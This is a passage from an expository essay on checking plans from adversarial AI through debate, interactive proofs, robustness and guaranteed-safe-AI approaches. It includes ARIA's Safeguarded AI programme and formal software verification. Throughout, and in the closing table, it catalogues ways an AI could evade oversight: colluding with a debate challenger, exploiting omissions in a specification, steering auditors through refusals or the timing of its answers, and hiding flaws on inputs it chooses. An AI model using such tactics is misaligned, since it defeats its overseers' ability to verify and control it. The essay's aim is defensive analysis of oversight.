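After d rounds, a person judges the one sub-claim that remains. If the original claim is false, each pick finds another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so the proposer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching the proposer. With 99 sub-claims at each of five levels and ρ = 4, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024, while the full tree has about 9.5 billion final sub-claims.

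The challenger does not have to identify which sub-claim is false, so hiding the flaw does not help the proposer. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

This also reduces the need for a second AI. The challenger only solves an optimisation problem and makes random choices. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, the auditor could run a short program that does both, leaving the proposer as the only AI. The auditor would still have to confirm that the sub-claims, if correct, settle the claim.

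Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every step of a decomposition has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final questions are different, the challenger and the judge together need to consult human judgement on the order of ρᵈ times. This count includes the challenger's own queries, so the result does not contradict the earlier proof, in which the judge looks at one final position but the challenger already knows which line of play leads there.

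Experiments with debate are less conclusive than the theory. Li and colleagues cite three studies of language models with some evidence that debate helps weaker judges assess the output of other models. None of this directly addresses a challenger that tries to lose.

### What one AI can still prove

Supporters of a single prover have found a similar limit. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied computations that consult a random oracle, which answers each new question at random and gives the same answer if the question is repeated. They proved that no protocol lets a verifier check all such computations while asking the oracle substantially fewer questions than running them would take. This holds even for interactive protocols that only have to withstand provers with limited computing power.

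The proof develops the argument about the one bad contract. Suppose the result depends on each of 10,000 answers and the verifier asks about 100 of them. If someone changes one answer at random, she has about a 1 per cent chance of noticing. A cheating AI can look up the changed answer, pretend it hasn't changed, and otherwise behave like the honest AI. The verifier will then nearly always accept a result that has become false.

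Human judgement is not random, however, and not every result depends on every answer. Chen and colleagues use both facts to bring back proofs with one AI. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes a later question, the definition allows for that too. Their simplest protocol for such computations combines a commitment with spot checks:

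1. The AI runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic code that fixes the list.
2. The AI proves that it knows a list matching the code, and that the computation asks exactly these questions and accepts when it receives these answers. An existing cryptographic protocol by Joe Kilian does this with very little communication.
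3. The verifier picks 2/ε places in the list at random. The AI reveals the entries there and proves that they match the code. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle herself and rejects if any answer differs.

The code stops the AI from making up answers after it learns which places the verifier has picked. Suppose more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong. The probability that the verifier misses them all is at most

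(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e⁻²,

or about 14 per cent. If at most a fraction ε are wrong, the result is correct anyway, because the computation is robust.

The number of questions the verifier asks does not depend on the length of the list. With ε = 1 per cent, it asks 200, whether the list contains ten thousand questions or a billion. Chen and colleagues show that the probability of accepting a false claim is at most 1/2, including the small chance that someone breaks the cryptography. Ten independent runs reduce this to less than one in a thousand and take 2,000 questions.

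Chen and colleagues also give versions that need no cryptography and hold against every prover, with an error of at most 2^−σ for any chosen σ:

| Computation | Guarantee holds against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known from the start | Every prover | On the order of σ/ε |
| Robust, answers can affect later questions, in d stages | Every prover | Roughly σd/ε |
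| Robust, with cryptography | Provers limited to polynomial time | 2/ε per run |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Provers limited to polynomial time | 1 |

In the versions that hold against every prover, the verifier does more than ask questions, and part of her work grows with ε times the total number of questions in the computation.

The protocol in the last row does not require robustness. The AI commits to one polynomial for the questions and another for the answers. The verifier picks a random field element u and checks that the oracle's answer to question number u matches the committed answer. Two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so one check is enough.

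But question number u is usually not a real question, so a person could not answer it. The protocol suits databases, because anyone can extend a table of values to a low-degree polynomial. It could also work for a program that consults a table of solved endgames, if someone the auditor trusts has computed the extension.

Li and colleagues connect the two approaches. An ε-robust computation has fractional block sensitivity at most on the order of 1/ε. Their protocol can give more weight to the answers that matter most, unlike the spot checks, which treat all answers alike. Chen and colleagues require an explicit description of the whole computation at the start, whereas debaters can break a claim down as they go.

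### Which games tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistaken answer could overturn would mean little. This is reasonable for a review of many studies, but in a game against an opponent, one mistaken answer can usually change who wins.

In the 20-turn negotiation, when a program chooses the player's moves, the plan works only if the client would accept all ten billion final contracts, because the opponent can steer the talks towards any she would reject. Changing a single verdict changes the result, so ε has to be below 10⁻¹⁰. The protocol then needs more than 20 billion questions, which is more than twice as many as asking her about every contract.

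Without a program, there are 10²⁰ final positions, and the game is no more robust. A player can turn a lost game into a won one by changing the verdicts in all 10¹⁰ lines of play that one strategy leaves open, again a fraction of 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. The same holds for turning a win into a loss, so this limit applies whatever the client's preferences are.

Fractional block sensitivity gives the same number. On the player's turns, the proposer only has to name a winning move, which doesn't raise the sensitivity. On each of the opponent's ten turns, all ten replies have to be safe, so each turn has sensitivity 10, and the product over the ten turns is 10¹⁰. By the lower bound of Li and colleagues, a challenger that treats the client as a black box needs on the order of ten billion verdicts to find the flaw. It can do better only if it understands her preferences well enough to see which lines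 of play lead to the flaw. A strong AI may well do this, but then the guarantee depends on the AI's skill.

Asking more people does not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer, which protects against scattered mistakes. But with five people for each of the ten billion contracts, three changed answers about one contract still reverse the result, and three out of 50 billion is an even smaller fraction than one out of ten billion.

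The method could work for a plan whose success depends on many separate contests. Suppose a company negotiates 1,000 small deals, each with 100 possible lines of play, and the plan succeeds if most of the deals are acceptable. The AI claims it can guarantee two-thirds of them. The majority vote has a sensitivity of about 4 and each deal has a sensitivity of 100, so one random check exposes a failing plan with probability at least 1/400. About 1,840 checks, each with one question to the client, would catch a failing plan with 99 per cent probability, whereas covering every line would take 100,000 questions. But the deals have to be independent. If the opponent can use one bad deal to spoil the others, the plan again depends on a single outcome.

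Plans that face only chance can also be robust, for example if the AI claims a success rate of 90 per cent and the client needs only 50. The auditor can test such a plan by sampling, so the AI's proof helps mainly when the simulations need more computing power than she has. Chen and colleagues have not tested their protocols in practice, and they say it is an open question which realistic tasks are robust enough.

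For games against an opponent, a more promising approach is to remove the black box before the game starts. If the client cares only about the price, the delivery date and the warranty, and there are ten price bands, ten dates and five warranties, she can judge all 500 combinations in advance. Her answers form a table that becomes part of the formula, and a single AI can then prove its plan with the polynomial protocol. The proof takes her table as given, including any mistakes she made filling it in.

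## What a valid certificate does not guarantee

A valid certificate for a game plan shows that the plan wins under the written rules, within a time limit, by a written definition of winning. Soundness stops the AI from lying about any of this. But the certificate is no evidence that the rules, the limit and the definition fit the world in which the player will carry out the plan. Sceptics think most of the danger lies in such a mismatch, and their argument doesn't depend on a flaw in any protocol.

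### A winning plan that floods a campsite

Suppose a reservoir can hold three units of water and is full. On each of two days, the player can keep the gates closed, open the small gate to release one unit, or open the main gate to release two units, or all the water if less than two units remain. The weather, which acts as the opponent, then adds one unit of rain or none. The player wins if the reservoir never has to hold more than three units.

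If she keeps the gates closed on the first day, she loses when it rains. Opening the small gate on both days always wins, and so does opening the main gate on both days. There are only four patterns of weather, so the auditor can check both plans by hand:

| Weather | Level after each day, small gate | Level after each day, main gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Dry, rain | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
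| Rain, dry | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Rain, rain | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

Now suppose there is a campsite below the dam, and opening the main gate floods it. The rules don't include the campsite. An AI that recommends the main gate can prove that its plan wins and that each move leads to a winning position, without making any false claims.

The auditor could add a condition that the campsite stays dry. The main-gate plan would then lose, and the small-gate plan would still win. But she can add this condition only if she knows about the campsite and what the main gate does to it. The AI may know this when she doesn't.

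She can't simply prefer the gentler plan either, because both certificates assume that at most one unit of rain falls in a day. If two units can fall, the small-gate plan may lead to an overflow on the first day, while the main-gate plan never does.

### Chance and other agents

Wäldchen's note lists four complications of real plans: chance, other agents (including the AI itself), the AI's possibly better model of the world, and the unknown time horizon. He sees a way to deal with chance and other agents, and assumes away the other two.

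The protocols can handle chance, but they take the probabilities from the rules. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, and the rules give each a 99.9 per cent chance of success. A correct proof would certify that the plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If the true chance for each step is 99.5 per cent, the plan succeeds only about 61 per cent of the time.

An auditor who is unsure of a probability can let the opponent choose it from a range. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests something similar for human behaviour, which is too complex for a model that is both accurate and easy to understand. The model would list a set of ways each person might behave, and the plan would have to be safe under all of them. A wider set makes the conclusion safer but lets fewer plans pass. For example, a plan that needs a colleague's help to win will fail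 if the model allows the colleague to refuse.

Other agents are not a problem for the protocols as long as they can only make moves listed in the rules. A winning strategy then works even if they all conspire against the player.

The AI itself is harder to include in the game. In the protocols, it only answers questions. If it can also act in the world, for example by controlling the gates or persuading the person who does, the auditor has to treat it as an opponent. A plan that still wins would be very reassuring, but the rules would have to list everything the AI could do, including things nobody has thought of.

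### When the AI knows the world better

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1 per cent, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000.

The bound holds only if ε applies to the steps the plan takes, and an adversarial AI can choose those steps. Suppose the model is correct on 99.9 per cent of positions. A plan through 100 positions picked at random would avoid every error about 90 per cent of the time. An AI that knew where the errors were could choose a plan that always reaches one, and the certificate would still be valid.

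An auditor who has every move certified during play has a partial defence, because she can compare each new position with the rules and stop if they don't allow it. Two units of rain in one day would show her that the model was wrong, but only after the rain had fallen. She can also only notice errors in things that the model tracks. Her check would miss a flooded campsite, because the water level in the reservoir would still be exactly what the model predicted.

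### After the time limit

Suppose the town needs one unit of water from the reservoir on the third day. The small-gate plan always leaves at least that much. The main-gate plan leaves nothing if the second day is dry, and its certificate doesn't rule this out because it covers only two days. The auditor could ask for a longer plan, but that would make the proof harder and give errors in the model more time to affect the outcome.

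In some games, she can avoid the time limit. The AI describes a set of safe positions that includes the current one, then proves that from every safe position, the player has a move after which the next position is also safe, whatever the opponent does. This claim has the form "for all positions, there is a move such that, for all replies …", however long the game lasts. In the reservoir game, the safe positions are those with at most three units. Opening the small gate leaves at most two, so one unit of rain brings the level to at most three, which is still safe. The player can therefore prevent overflow for as long as the rules remain true.

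Engineers already use such guarantees to show that controllers will keep robots and drones within a safe region. The method works only if the safe region has a manageable description, and it is better suited to plans that must prevent something than to plans that must achieve something.

### Can people check a plan that matters?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which the research institute MIRI also hosts on its website, that people cannot check the plans they would most need from a superhuman AI. He has in mind a "pivotal" act, one powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His argument runs as follows:

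1. People cannot already carry out such an act, so the AI's plan must rely on something about the world that they don't know.
2. The plan takes effect through the real world, which is vast and which people only partly understand.
3. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.
4. If they can fully understand a plan's effects in advance, the AI that made it is much weaker than they are in that area.

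He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. They still could not tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know.

Interactive proofs refute the fourth step for games with written rules, because the auditor can confirm that a plan wins without understanding the strategy. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe.

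His argument combines two advantages that a superhuman AI might have: it might be better at working out the consequences of known rules, and it might know rules that people don't. Interactive proofs remove the danger from the first advantage but not from the second. For example, random questions about a thirteenth-century model of the world would not reveal that the air comes out cold, however many the verifier asked.

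The disagreement is therefore about whether people can write down the relevant facts before they ask for a plan. The best theories in physics are extremely accurate in many settings, which offers some hope, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical laws would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that one can't derive from the laws alone.

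Yudkowsky also expects attempts to play AIs off against each other to fail once the AIs can reason about each other's code and agree to cooperate. Such cooperation would undermine debate, but not a protocol with a single prover.

### Confining the AI to mathematical questions

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* replies to Yudkowsky by proposing to confine a powerful AI so that it can communicate only with a verifier program, and to ask it only mathematically specified questions. The verifier carries out an interactive proof with the AI, and only the result leaves the confined system. Nobody reads the AI's messages, so it cannot persuade or manipulate anyone and can only choose whether to prove the correct answer.

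The auditor can extract a design from the AI through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose she wants a design that meets a formal specification and is at most 1,000 bits long. She first asks whether there is a valid one of at most 500 bits, then keeps halving the range until she knows the shortest possible length, which takes about ten questions. She next asks whether any valid design of that length starts with 0. If not, the first bit is 1. She finds the remaining bits in the same way. This gives her the shortest valid design, or the first in alphabetical order if there are several. The AI can't influence which design she gets, because it has to prove every answer.

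This would prevent the AI from picking the most harmful of several winning plans. In the reservoir game, the auditor could ask for the winning plan that releases the least water. But if the specification leaves out the campsite, even that plan may be harmful.

The AI can also refuse to answer. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this potentially fatal to the approach, because an AI could use refusals to steer people towards the questions it wants them to ask. If the auditor asks 20 questions and carries on after each refusal, the AI can choose among 2²⁰ (more than a million) patterns of answering and refusing. If she commits to stopping at the first refusal, only 21 outcomes are possible, but she would also have to stop whenever the AI honestly couldn't find a proof. The AI could also signal through the timing of its answers, which she can prevent by always waiting the same amount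 of time.

The proposal lists finding software vulnerabilities, breaking codes and designing hardware as clearly possible uses, though probably not pivotal ones. Designing nanotechnology would be pivotal, but it is unclear whether anyone could write a specification for it. So the reply to Yudkowsky succeeds only if some pivotal task has a complete mathematical description.

### Checking a stronger successor

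A similar dispute concerns whether an AI that takes only actions it can prove are good could build a more capable successor. It seems that it couldn't, because it can't predict what the successor will do and so can't prove in advance that all of the successor's actions will be good.

With interactive proofs, the weaker AI can require its successor to propose each action and prove that the action is good before carrying it out. The weaker AI then doesn't have to predict what its successor will do. In principle, the same small verifier could check the proofs from a chain of increasingly capable systems.

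Checking that a successor's actions are good requires a formal definition of "good" that covers each action's consequences and how it combines with earlier ones, since two harmless actions may do harm together. The successor must also be unable to act without approval. It will probably understand the world better than its predecessor, so it could look for actions that are good only according to the predecessor's outdated model.

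### Copying human judgement into a program

When a plan depends on a person's judgement and there are too many outcomes to judge in advance, the auditor might ask the AI to write a program that imitates the person. Researchers call this *distillation*. The program could agree with the person on almost every input but differ on one where it matters.

One theorem shows that an auditor can guard against this under certain conditions. Let g be the person's judgement, which gives a yes or no for every input of n bits, and let f be the AI's program. Both must belong to a known class of efficient programs, each described by n² bits. The auditor may consult the person only before she puts f into use. Afterwards she has to decide for each input whether to accept f's answer or flag it. The proof uses the following procedure:

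1. The auditor asks the person about n³ random inputs. Let B be the set of all programs in the class that match every answer.
2. A program that disagrees with the person on at least 1/n of all inputs matches every answer with probability at most about e^(−n²). There are 2^(n²) programs in the class, so the chance that any such program is in B is at most about (2/e)^(n²), which is tiny when n is large.
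3. The AI states how many programs B contains and proves it interactively.
4. For each new input, the AI has to prove that more than 99 per cent of the programs in B agree with f. If it can't, the auditor flags the input.

If f is a perfect copy and the AI is honest, the auditor flags at most 1 per cent of inputs. If f is wrong on one randomly chosen input, then with 99 per cent probability nearly all the programs in B agree with the person on that input, and so disagree with f. The AI can't prove otherwise, so the auditor flags the input.

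The main weakness is that the theorem requires the dangerous input to be random, while an adversarial AI would choose it. Suppose the person makes a single exception to a simple rule. The random questions will almost certainly miss the exception, and nearly all the programs in B may follow the rule without it. If f also ignores the exception, the AI can choose that input and truthfully prove that nearly all of B agrees with f on it, and the auditor will accept the wrong answer. Extending the theorem to inputs that the AI chooses is an open problem.

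The procedure is also far from practical. As written, the proof needs n to be at least 10,000 to keep false alarms to 1 per cent, which means asking the person a trillion questions. The AI must count programs in an enormous set and stay available to prove its answer for every new input.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Wäldchen assumes that the world model is correct, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues make it a central part of the problem. They use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches that combine three components:

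- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model.

The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and should err on the side of caution where possible. The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For world models, the scale starts with no model, then moves up to simulators whose workings nobody can inspect, models that experts have fully audited, and formally verified abstractions of physical laws. The highest level uses specifications so general that they hold in every possible world and need no model.

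The interactive proof for games would probably reach level 9 on the 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, which requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and understand. But a level 9 verifier does not help if the specification omits something important. An AI that optimises for a rough measure of harm may find cases where the measure looks good but the harm is serious.

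The specification must also be something the AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep trying to get more. Wäldchen's thresholds have this property, because an AI whose plan must earn at least 700 gains nothing from earning 7,000. An AI required to earn as much as possible would always have a reason to take another shortcut.

Critics can object that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out a dangerous plan would itself need an accurate model, so such models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

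The second reply does little for a weak auditor, because it shows that the AI might have an accurate model but not that she could obtain or recognise one. If she asks an adversarial AI for its model, it can leave out the campsite. The third reply is stronger because people can criticise a written assumption, but they still have to notice what is missing.

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

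Both aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

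In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme had moved the £18 million meant for training AI systems into tools for modelling and proof, and it is due to end in late 2027. She expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

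The stated reasons for these changes are the pace of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, so the changes don't show that the approach fails. But they move the programme towards software, where the world model is easiest to write. Modelling other fields takes much more groundwork. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry to model its supply chains.

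### Proofs about real software

A large project from October 2026 produced guarantees with explicit limits. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Such proofs had previously taken experts years. The new proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and a separate program, Rocq, checks them.

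The specifications came from existing tests, which are small programs that feed unusual inputs to a library to check for crashes. A test can try only some inputs, while a proof covers every input its specification allows. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the claim that 239 test programs will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes.

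That claim holds for single-threaded programs within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports Anthropic's warning that verified software can still contain errors. It also describes a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. A similar bug that needed a slightly larger input would fall outside the guarantee.

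A program can also run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule its designers meant it to follow. Given only the source code, the model found eight by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. When the researchers also told it which rule each program should follow, it found all 21, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

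The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of a specification, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the bug broke. A designer has to write down all the important rules without knowing which one will matter. Writing in *Cyber Defence* about companies that hope to verify the world's software, Metz similarly says that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

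Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. A proof checker can't do this, because its input doesn't include the conjecture people had in mind. Mint reported that when the Lean organisations certified the Riemann hypothesis, they certified both the proof and the statement.

The checker itself may contain mistakes. Lean has had bugs, which is one reason programmers have written its core in several languages and compare the results, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The software that runs a proven protocol may also fail to match it. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026)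 reports that it exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, and that the team does not promise that all three match. Even if they do, the proof shows only where the reply came from, not whether it is true or harmless.

### Guarantees and their limits

The table brings together the main kinds of certificate. Every row also assumes that the checking software works correctly.

| What the certificate establishes | Main assumptions | What an adversarial AI could still do |
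|---|---|---|
| The player can win from this position (one AI, random questions) | The rules and the definition of winning are right; the AI cannot predict the random numbers | Withhold the moves; rely on errors in the rules |
| Each accepted move keeps the position winning | As above, and the auditor sees the real position correctly | Suggest the most harmful winning move; stop helping halfway |
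| A written program beats every opponent | The rules list everything the opponents can do | Choose a winning program with harmful side effects |
| The same, checked with two provers | The two provers cannot communicate | Pass information between them |
| A program beats chance with a stated probability | The probabilities in the rules are right | Choose a plan that depends on a wrong probability |
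| The player can keep the position safe without a time limit | The rules stay true; the safe set leaves out nothing important | Cause harm within the "safe" set |
| A trained verifier accepts the plan | The AI argues much like the provers used in training | Find a misleading argument that they did not find |
| One AI defeated another in a debate | The challenger really tries to win and is strong enough | Collude with the challenger; hide a flaw it cannot find |
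| A computation based on human answers is correct | A small share of wrong answers cannot change the result | Little within the computation, but most games against an opponent fail the assumption |
| A program's answer matches a person's judgement on a random input | The judgement fits a known class of programs; the AI proves its answer each time | Place the flaw on an input of its choice |
| A software test never crashes | The input is under the size limit; the model of the computer is right | Exploit faults that cause no crash, or larger inputs |
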